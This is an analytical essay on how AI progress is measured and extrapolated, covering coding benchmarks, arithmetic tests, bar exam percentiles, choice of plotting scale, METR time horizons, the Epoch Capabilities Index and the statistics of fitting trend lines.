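OpenAI published its first Codex results in July 2021. It tested the model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks it had written for the purpose, and counted a solution as correct if it passed automatic checks. Codex solved 28.8% on the first attempt and GPT-3 solved none. In the same year, Nye and colleagues remarked that language models could write simple programs but struggled to add long numbers, or even to predict the output of programs they could write. Shumer's essay gives the opposite order, with arithmetic coming before software.

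Programmers were soon using these models at work. GitHub built Codex into Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the user types, and put it on general sale in June 2022. In an experiment that year, researchers at GitHub and Microsoft asked 95 programmers to write a small web server. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. The task suited the tool and the companies had a product to sell, so the saving on ordinary work was probably smaller. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who is not an enthusiast, also thought the tools were useful. In *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2023, he called code generation the most successful practical application of language models so far, but added that the models were much less reliable at long or complex programs.

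DeepMind's AlphaCode attempted harder problems. In February 2022, DeepMind reported that AlphaCode would have ranked, on average, within the top 54% of entrants in ten recent programming contests. To achieve this, it generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and submitted no more than ten.

The next widely used benchmark, SWE-bench, appeared in October 2023. Its tasks are real bug reports and feature requests from twelve open-source Python projects, and a model has to change the project's code so that the tests pass. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 2% of them. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human developers had checked for fairness. On this subset, Claude 2 scored 4.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview scored about 94% in April 2026.

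By then OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark, because it had found faulty checks in many of the remaining tasks and signs that models had seen solutions during training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI. The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 23% in September 2025, and Anthropic reported about 78% for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later.

Coding has thus improved enormously since 2022, from short functions and suggestions to unaided repairs of large projects. Shumer is right about the direction and about the size of the recent gains. But his sequence mentions no coding at all before 2024, and readers are left to imagine that it started from nothing. (How well such scores reflect engineers' daily work is a separate question.)

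### Then and now on the same kind of task

A fairer comparison keeps the task as similar as the records allow.

| Task | Earlier result | Later result | What the pair supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 29% (GPT-3, 2020) | 20 of 20 (each of three leading models, October 2026) | The weakness has gone, and this test can't show further gains |
| Multiplying slightly longer numbers | 59% on three digits (GPT-4, 2023) | 20 of 20 on four digits (the same three models) | A definite gain of unknown size, since the later task was harder |
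| Writing short functions (HumanEval, one attempt) | 29% (Codex, 2021) | 90% (GPT-4o, 2024) | A large gain on an ability that was already useful at the start |
| Repairing real projects (SWE-bench Verified) | 4% (Claude 2, 2023) | 94% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | A very large gain, partly due to better tools around the model |

None of these pairs is a perfect match. GPT-3's prompt included solved examples, whereas the 2026 models had none but could reason at length. Claude 2 had to write each repair in one attempt, whereas later models could search the project, run tests and try again. A perfect score on 20 problems is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with an 86% success rate would achieve it about 5% of the time. The 120 correct products are better evidence, since a model would need a success rate of about 97.5% to have the same chance of getting them all right.

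The length of the numbers also matters. Suppose a model gets each column of an addition right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It will get 99% of ten-digit sums right, but only 37% of thousand-digit sums. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors per column, those figures rise to 99.9% and 90%. Someone testing ten-digit sums would report almost no change, while someone testing thousand-digit sums would report a large improvement. The assumption of independent errors is plausible, because Bie and colleagues found that mistaken carries, one of the two most common kinds of error in their tests, occurred roughly independently.

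A forecaster can get any slope by comparing different tasks at the two dates. In 2021 AI could write short programs, and in February 2026 a Google team showed that GPT-5 could not reliably add two long numbers when told to write just the answer. A line between these two results would show AI getting worse, and it would be as unjustified as the line from arithmetic to software.

Both tasks may reflect one underlying ability, since writing out intermediate steps helped models both to add and to predict what a program would do. If they do, it doesn't matter which task the forecaster picks. But showing this would require testing the same models on both tasks at both dates to see whether the scores rise together.

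### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

The causes of difficulty are different for a neural network than for people, who see software as a step up from arithmetic because they learn to multiply years before they learn to program. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, whereas people wouldn't expect a 99-digit sum to be easier than a 98-digit one. The likely reason is that the model receives numbers in groups of three digits, with one or two digits left over at the end if the length doesn't divide evenly.

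Training matters just as much. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues taught small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. With standard training, on problems and answers alone, a network got fewer than 1% of products right, and a larger network did no better. When the training began with written-out steps and gradually removed them, a network of the same small size reached 100% without writing anything down. The standard network had learned the digits at both ends of the answer but not those in the middle. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, whereas a middle digit depends on many pairs of digits and on everything carried from the right. Bai and colleagues concluded that the network had failed to learn these long-range connections.

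In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) disputes that multiplication involves such connections. Wei laid out two binary numbers as a grid and used a tiny network that repeatedly updates each cell based only on neighbouring cells. The network has 321 adjustable numbers, while even a small language model has hundreds of millions. After training on numbers of two to six binary digits, it made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. Small transformers working on the same grid failed at lengths that were not in their training data.

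The grid given to Wei's network already contains the product of every pair of digits, so the network only has to line up the products and carry. It also can't do any task besides multiplication. Wei's claim that multiplication "was never as hard as people thought" is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover language models. The experiment does show that a task can be trivial for one system and nearly impossible for another.

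Language is a similar case. Davis reported that as of May 2023 no AI could reliably solve elementary word problems. In one example, George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, gives Harriet 31 cents in exact change, and gets back half of her pennies. A ten-year-old can work out how much money he ends up with. The same models wrote essays with hardly a grammatical mistake, which most ten-year-olds cannot do.

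Ege Erdil, a forecaster formerly at the research group Epoch AI, offers a partial explanation based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. On this account, evolution has had much longer to make people efficient at seeing and moving than at science or mathematics, so AI may match people more easily in science and mathematics. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recalls a 2016 table of what AI could do, made by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

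Erdil thinks extrapolation is often reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but poor for tasks it can't do at all, and he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from the second kind. If he is right, a forecaster who insists on a matched series will have no data to plot for the abilities that matter most. That still doesn't justify borrowing a trend from another task. Erdil instead estimates how much computing and data a new ability would need, using the human brain as a guide.

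### What else has to stay the same

Measurements of one model on a single task can differ greatly, even on the same day. The figure in this table for GPT-3 without examples is from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

| What the testers changed | Model and task | One result | The other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-3, three-digit addition | 34% without | 80% with |
| Number of attempts | Codex, HumanEval | 29% with one | 70% if any of 100 may count |
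| Pass mark | A Google model, predicting the output of small programs | About 0% under the original rule | 26.5% if the right value may have the wrong name |
| Written-out reasoning | Qwen3.5-0.8B, 220 arithmetic problems | 23 right without | 3 right with |

The last row looks odd, since reasoning usually helps. Mohsenvand limited each reply to about 32,000 tokens, the short pieces of text in which models read and write, and this very small model used them all on every problem it failed. Larger models hit the same limit. Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors were replies that ran out of tokens, so a higher limit might have raised its score without any change to the model. If a forecaster compares a run with a low token limit from one year with a run with a high limit from the next, the difference in scores will reflect the change in limit as well as any change in ability.

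The format of a question can also affect results. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave models the same multiplication problems as text, as pictures and, where possible, as speech. Models usually did best with text. They recognized the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every format, so the errors came from the multiplication rather than from misreading or mishearing the numbers.

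Scores can rise because an error in the marking was corrected. In May 2025 sanand0 reported that no model had solved the nine-digit multiplication. The June 2026 update corrected the expected answer, an 18-digit number that the marking program had rounded. A model that answered correctly in 2025 could therefore have been marked wrong. Nobody reran the older models, so some of the apparent improvement may be due only to the correction.

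A forecast of what users will be able to get done should allow the best tools available at each date, which for arithmetic includes the Python method of 2022. If the forecast is about the network itself, tools should be forbidden at both dates. Shumer's comparison allows them at only one. The 2022 chatbot had to do arithmetic without tools, while the coding systems of 2026 can run their programs, read the error messages and try again.

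### The bar exam and its comparison groups

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400, above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam.

Eric Martínez, then a researcher at MIT, asked who the other test takers were. The figure of 90% appeared to come from people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Martínez compared the same score with other groups and got these estimates:

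| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam |
|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th |
| July test takers | below 69th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd |
| People who passed | about 48th |

Losey, in *Something Big is Happening — But Not What You Think*, calls Shumer's bar exam claim a myth because GPT-4 ranked in the 15th percentile on the written parts. That ranking doesn't refute the claim, because it compares GPT-4 only with candidates who passed. Martínez also criticized the graders of GPT-4's essays for not following the official marking procedure, which is more damaging because it leaves the score of 298 itself in some doubt. Martínez did reproduce the multiple-choice result, and found that solved examples with written-out reasoning raised it significantly.

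Losey, a practising lawyer, adds that OpenAI and Google models failed on real bar exam questions in his own tests in 2025. It is more likely that he and OpenAI's graders had different standards for a passing answer than that AI became worse at law in the two years after OpenAI's announcement. To find out whether the models had improved, either he or OpenAI's graders would have to mark both sets of answers.

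## Choosing a scale on which to plot progress

Even when the same test is run the same way at every date, the choice of axis affects whether the results form a straight line and how fast progress looks. Suppose the best AI scores 2% on a benchmark one year, 50% the next and 98% the year after. On a percentage axis, these scores form a straight line that rises 48 points a year. Extending the line another year gives a score of 146%, which is above the maximum of 100%.

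Plotting log-odds avoids forecasts above 100%. The formula is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of tasks the AI solves. In the example, the odds of success are 1 to 49, then even, then 49 to 1, so the log-odds are −3.9, 0 and 3.9. These steps are equal, as they are on the percentage scale, but another step of the same size gives odds of 2,401 to 1, or 99.96%.

The choice of scale also changes how past progress looks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Claude 2 (July 2023) scored 4.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 80.9% and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) about 94%. In percentage points, the pace was similar before and after November 2025, at between two and a half and three points a month. In log-odds, it rose from about 0.16 a month to at least 0.26. One analyst could therefore report steady progress and another a sharp acceleration from the same three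 scores.

Log-odds are usually more informative near the top of a test. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, which may matter a great deal to users, but on a percentage axis it looks no bigger than going from 50% to 51%. But log-odds also magnify faults in the test. Mythos Preview's score of 94% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified leaves 30 failures. If ten of those 30 tasks are impossible because their checks are wrong, dropping them would raise both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 by a little under two percentage points. In log-odds, Mythos Preview would gain 0.4 and Opus 4.5 only 0.1. Log-odds are also undefined at 0% and 100%, so they can't show any progress within a run of zeros like the early GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2.

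Neither axis measures ability itself, because the size of a step also depends on which tasks the test's designers chose. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that solves 60 more of them gains 20 points, whether it has become much better at mathematics or has picked up one skill that 60 similar problems happened to need.

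### Saturation, and the trouble with school grades

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all its tasks, so it no longer distinguishes between them. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, this tends to happen within one to three years. The scores it lists for three mathematics benchmarks illustrate saturation. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong high-school students, and FrontierMath is much harder than either. A dash means no score is listed.

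| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | – | 6% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high setting (January 2025) | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5, high setting (August 2025) | – | 91% | 27% |

After March 2023, GSM8K scores could rise by at most eight more points, and FrontierMath would have shown almost no progress until December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 9%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that researchers keep replacing old tests with harder ones whose scores are not comparable, so there is no scale on which to draw a long trend line. Nobody can forecast scores on the tests that will challenge the AI systems of 2035 either, because nobody has written those tests yet.

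School grades like Aschenbrenner's don't avoid the problem, because they are only ranks, which have an order but no set distances between them. Numbering "preschooler", "high-schooler" and "PhD student" 1, 2 and 3 gives a straight line, while numbering them 1, 2 and 10 gives a steep acceleration, and both keep the order. The distances are disputed even for real children. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* notes that when psychologists combine tests for different ages into one scale, some methods make the differences between pupils shrink as they get older and others make them grow.

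Ranking AI models against each other doesn't help either, because a company that splits one large improvement into a hundred small releases would add a hundred places to the ranking without making any more progress.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. Any task that people can finish has a length, so this scale can cover both easy and hard tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method, which has five steps.

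1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The paper used 170, mostly in software. The shortest took people seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest took 30 hours.

2. Time skilled people on them. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary mean. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the length.

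3. Run each AI about eight times on every task, and mark each run as a success or a failure. Where a task has a sliding score, the pass mark is roughly what a human expert achieves.

4. For each AI, fit a logistic curve, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*. Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* the task's length. The number *a* reflects how well the AI does overall, and *b* is the amount by which its log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

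5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

For example, suppose that *a* is 3.6 and *b* is 0.6, with *t* in minutes. A 50% chance means log-odds of zero, so log₂ *t* is 3.6/0.6 = 6, and the horizon is 64 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39, so log₂ *t* is about 3.7, and the horizon is 13 minutes. On 128-minute tasks, the log-odds are −0.6 and the AI succeeds 35% of the time. The 50% horizon here is about five times as long as the 80% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% ones.

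METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date on a log scale. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. This 3,300-fold range is far more than any single older benchmark could cover. The points lie close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the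 rest. Someone who gives it the same kind of task every day may therefore see it succeed nearly every time or hardly ever.

The 80% horizon is also less informative than it looks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the results on every task affect both horizons. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa explained that getting better at long tasks can lower an AI's 80% horizon, because the curve becomes shallower and can drop at the short end. Getting better at short tasks can also lower the 50% horizon. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* reports that if the data are edited so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it had failed, its 50% horizon drops by about a quarter, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% sooner.

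A 99% horizon would be more useful for work where errors have serious consequences, but METR cannot measure one. Kwa estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no AI could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Small changes in the fitting procedure also matter. Until March 2026, METR's program mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. An error like that makes the trend look steeper than it is, which is worse for a forecaster than an error that shifts every model equally.

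The choice of people to time adds more uncertainty but does less harm to trends. On a small set of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so timing staff instead would make the horizons much shorter. If the ratio were the same for short and long tasks, the line on the log scale would move down but keep its slope. If horizons double every seven months, making them ten times shorter would delay reaching any given horizon by about two years.

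The scale is least reliable for the longest tasks, where forecasters need it most. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. Most of the longer tasks also lack human timings, so estimates of their length could be consistently too high or too low, which would distort the recent part of the trend. In a further update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR also described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though their lengths are again estimates.

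### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps in difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), using METR's public data, which by then covered 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a curve that could rise faster in some places than others but never fall, and used the same curve for all 26 AIs. In a fuller version of the model, each task also had its own difficulty, which could lie above or below the curve.

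The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that took people 20 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that took 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

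Because a flexible curve can overfit, Nguyen and Fithian also tested theirs on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the model to four and predicted the results in the fifth, and did this for each group in turn. Their models predicted better than METR's kind of curve on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the two kinds of curve were nearly the same.

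This affects what a straight line on the chart means. If AI's underlying ability rose steadily, at a pace that normally doubles the horizon every six months, AI would manage 30-minute tasks soon after two-minute ones. This fifteenfold rise in the horizon, which would normally take almost two years, would appear on the chart as a sudden jump even though ability had risen steadily. Conversely, true horizons could have followed a straight line through this stretch only if ability had risen more slowly there.

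METR's published points show no such jump, and Nguyen and Fithian offer a possible reason. Their model gives each AI an ability score based on its results across all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's line may therefore measure ability on these tasks, with labels in minutes and hours that are somewhat wrong in the middle of the range. This is fairly good news for anyone extrapolating METR's trend, since ability is a reasonable thing to extrapolate.

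Nguyen and Fithian accept that the estimates have risen exponentially. Their calculation doesn't use release dates, so the rise is a finding, not an assumption. Their warning is about longer tasks, because nobody knows whether going from 30 hours to 300 makes a task harder for AI by the same amount as going from three hours to 30. Horizons could rise sharply without any breakthrough if difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours, or stall while AI keeps improving if difficulty climbs more steeply.

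*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives a good reason to doubt that doubling the horizon means doubling the ability. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. The essay suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in horizons. On this view, the finding that AI can do tasks twice as long every few months doesn't imply that it is getting twice as good.

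### Joining many benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation differently, by combining benchmarks that other people have already built and run. It relies on item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current version. The formula for a model's expected score *p* on a benchmark is:

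ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α(*C* − *D*)

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, reflects how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that together best fit all the scores.

To see how this joins two tests, suppose both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. B scores 12% on the hard test, so that test is two units above B. Model C scores 50% on the hard test, so C is level with that test and four units above A. A and C have no test in common, but B's scores on both tests connect them. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 connects two tests in this way, scoring 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, though scores so close to the ends of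 the range give only a rough estimate of its position.

Slopes matter because benchmarks differ in how widely their tasks vary in difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, are equally difficult overall. But a model needs to gain about 35 index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same rise in score is therefore a much larger advance on WeirdML, which someone comparing raw scores would miss.

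Combining benchmarks into one scale makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on one scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had taken every test. Epoch AI's *Overview* now counts 41 benchmarks. The calculation uses neither release dates nor computing power. Even so, the capability of the leading models rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale.

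The drawback is that the scores are harder to interpret. Epoch AI has since set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, both arbitrary numbers. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, values mean nothing by themselves, but equal differences should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The claim about differences is hard to defend because the distances between models depend on the logistic curve in the formula. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. The order of the models and the broad shape of the trend would change little.

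A harder problem is that designers write new benchmarks to challenge the latest models. Both the index and METR's horizons appear to speed up in 2024. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around then, just as companies began to release models trained to reason at length. The essay argues that the newer tests separate such models more sharply, and that METR's chart has a similar switch from very short tasks to longer ones. If so, part of the apparent acceleration could come from the tests. The evidence for this is far from conclusive, according to the essay, but the possibility makes the two measures weaker support for each other than they seem.

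Using the index also means assuming that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues call clearly false but useful. Given a model's index, their formula predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models do better than predicted on coding and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. The assumption fails more badly when comparing AI with people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty suits both. Although the index is a reasonable way to compare AI models with each other, it is therefore a poor way to forecast when they will match people.

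Index values can also change after publication. Each new benchmark or model changes the whole calculation, and Epoch AI may revise the two fixed points. The original paper used a different scale, on which GPT-5 scored about 2.65. Anyone forecasting that the best model will reach 170 by a certain date therefore needs to specify which version of the index will be used to judge the forecast.

### What each scale can be extrapolated to

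Prediction loss is another possible scale, and it needs no set of tasks. It measures how badly a language model predicts real text, by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%. The measure is precise and doesn't saturate like a benchmark, though it can never reach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares it to human reaction time, which is easy to measure exactly and is related to intelligence, although someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever.

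| Scale | What a forecaster can extrapolate to | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | The next scores on one benchmark, while they are in the middle of its range | The line runs past 100%, and nothing is left to forecast after saturation |
| Log-odds | Scores on one benchmark, including how fast the last failures disappear | It has no value at 0% or 100%, and a few faulty tasks distort the top |
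| Time horizon | The length of task that AI completes half the time, in the kind of work tested | Long tasks are scarce and mostly untimed, and equal multiples may not be equally hard |
| Capability index | The general level of AI models over many years, and their likely scores on the benchmarks included | The unit has no everyday meaning, and new benchmarks can shift the results |
| Prediction loss | How well future models will predict the same kind of text | Nobody knows in advance which abilities a given loss will bring |

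The best scale is usually the one that will be used to check the forecast. For forecasting whether an AI will pass 90% on a benchmark next year, the log-odds of past scores on that benchmark are more relevant than any index. Forecasting whether AI will complete week-long programming tasks requires time horizons, despite the doubts about long tasks. Claims about how fast AI is improving in general are the hardest to support, because they require equal steps on the chart to be equal steps in ability, and none of the five scales guarantees that.

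Forecasters sometimes extrapolate one scale and convert the result into another, which adds further error. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Scores on SWE-bench Verified alone predicted horizons less accurately than assuming the average horizon for every model. Even when converting from the capability scores, small errors matter, because adding a fixed amount to the score multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. The ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of each other, and an error of half that size changes the converted horizon by about 45%.

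## How many points to use, which ones, and how wide the error is

Even with one test and one scale, the estimated pace of progress depends on which models a forecaster compares. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 AI models on an enlarged set of tasks. The table below shows the doubling time implied by different pairs of those models. This is the number of days between the two releases divided by the number of doublings between their 50% horizons. The last column starts with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, and projects one year ahead at each pair's pace.

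| Pair of models | Horizons in minutes | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and its November 2023 version | 3.5 and 3.6 | about 16 years | 5.6 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and o3 (April 2025) | 60 and 121 | 50 days | about 800 hours |
| o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 121 and 320 | 158 days | 26 hours |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 and 320 | 151 days | 28 hours |

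The forecasts range from less than a day's work to nearly five months' work. In another pair, Claude Opus 4 came out five weeks after o3 with a shorter horizon of 101 minutes, so anyone who compared only those two would conclude that horizons were halving every four and a half months.

The short gaps between releases cause most of this disagreement. Each horizon could be too high or too low by roughly a factor of two, and an error of that size matters much more over 51 days than over three years. METR's 95% intervals are 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74 to 201 minutes for o3. The horizon could therefore have risen from 32 minutes to 201, doubling every 19 days, or fallen from 106 to 74. These two measurements are too imprecise to establish that AI improved at all between February and April 2025.

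The horizon grew 91-fold in the 986 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, so the same kind of error affects the estimated doubling time less. Combining opposite ends of the two intervals gives a doubling time between 112 and 213 days, and a forecast between 17 and 51 hours. These ranges are too wide, because the two estimates are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions. If their errors were independent, the 95% range for the doubling time would be about 121 to 190 days. It could be narrower still, since both models attempted the same tasks and some of the error affects them equally.

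METR used more than two points, fitting a straight line by regression to the logarithms of the horizons of models released since 2023. The regression line is the one that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. This gave a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. Continuing from 320 minutes at that pace gives 37 hours in November 2026, or 26 to 57 hours at the ends of the interval.

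The widest pair gave a doubling time within three weeks of METR's, so two points far apart can give a reasonable estimate of pace. But a forecaster with only one pair can't tell whether it resembles the pair in the last row of the table or the one in the second row.

### How snapshots get chosen

Few people pick their snapshots at random. People remember the silliest AI failures and the most impressive successes. Comparing the worst answer from 2022 with the best work from 2026 exaggerates progress, even if both examples are real. A sceptic can understate progress by comparing an impressive demonstration from 2023 with an embarrassing mistake from last week.

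Suppose ten equally good models each receive a horizon estimate with a typical error of a factor of 1.4, which roughly corresponds to an interval of a factor of two each way. On average, the highest estimate will be nearly three times the lowest. A forecaster who uses the lowest as the early snapshot and the highest as the late one will report a nearly threefold improvement, even though the models are equally good.

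A single striking result can also look like a trend. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at about 16 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus described the many alarmed posts that followed and pointed out that the model was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Marcus took this as a reason for calm. It is at least a reason to check a second measure before concluding from one point that the pace has changed.

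Many charts include only models that beat every earlier one. This makes sense for forecasting the best AI available, because small, cheap models would pull the line down even though they aren't at the frontier. But a model is more likely to set a record when its measurement happens to be too high. If the errors stay the same size, choosing only record-setters raises the whole line and leaves its slope roughly unchanged. If the errors grow over time, as METR's have, it raises the recent end more and makes the trend look steeper.

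METR warns that its list of horizons is not a complete record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent releases without an estimate. In January it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

Forecasts based only on public models also miss data from unreleased ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) used internal information to estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could still be read as showing a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that reading doesn't fit once the internal models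 are included. Readers can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The start date is the easiest choice to overlook. These are METR's doubling times in days for three start dates, before and after the January 2026 revision of its tasks:

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6-fold |
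| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

A trend that starts in 2024 is steeper than one that starts in 2019, so forecasters can choose a start date that gives the result they want. A late start is reasonable if something changed in how companies build AI, but the forecaster needs evidence of that change besides the steeper line. Starting later also leaves fewer points, which makes the slope less certain. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR first suggested a faster trend from 2024 based on six data points. The January results made the faster trend more plausible, though METR gave no uncertainty interval for its 89-day doubling time.

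The best way to keep these choices from skewing a forecast is to fix the rule for selecting points before looking at the results, for example "every model that led METR's list on its release date, from 2023 onwards". A forecaster who has already seen the chart can still report the forecasts that other start dates would give.

### What each extra point adds

A regression forecast has a standard formula for its error. If *n* points lie around a straight line, the variance of a forecast for date *x*₀ is:

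*s*²[1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − x̄)²/Σ(*xᵢ* − x̄)²]

Here *xᵢ* is the date of each observation, x̄ is the average date, and *s* measures how far the points typically lie from the line. Its square, *s*², is the sum of the squared residuals (the points' vertical distances from the line) divided by *n* − 2.

Each of the three terms in the brackets represents a source of error. The 1 represents the next model's scatter around the line, which remains even if the line is exactly right. The 1/*n* represents uncertainty about the line's height, which shrinks as points accumulate. The last term represents uncertainty about its slope. It grows with the square of the distance from the average date to the forecast date, and shrinks when the observations are spread widely in time. Ten more models released in the same month would therefore improve a long-range forecast less than one good measurement from several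 years earlier.

With two points, both residuals are zero and *n* − 2 is also zero, so *s*² is zero divided by zero. The formula therefore can't estimate the error, which may still be large.

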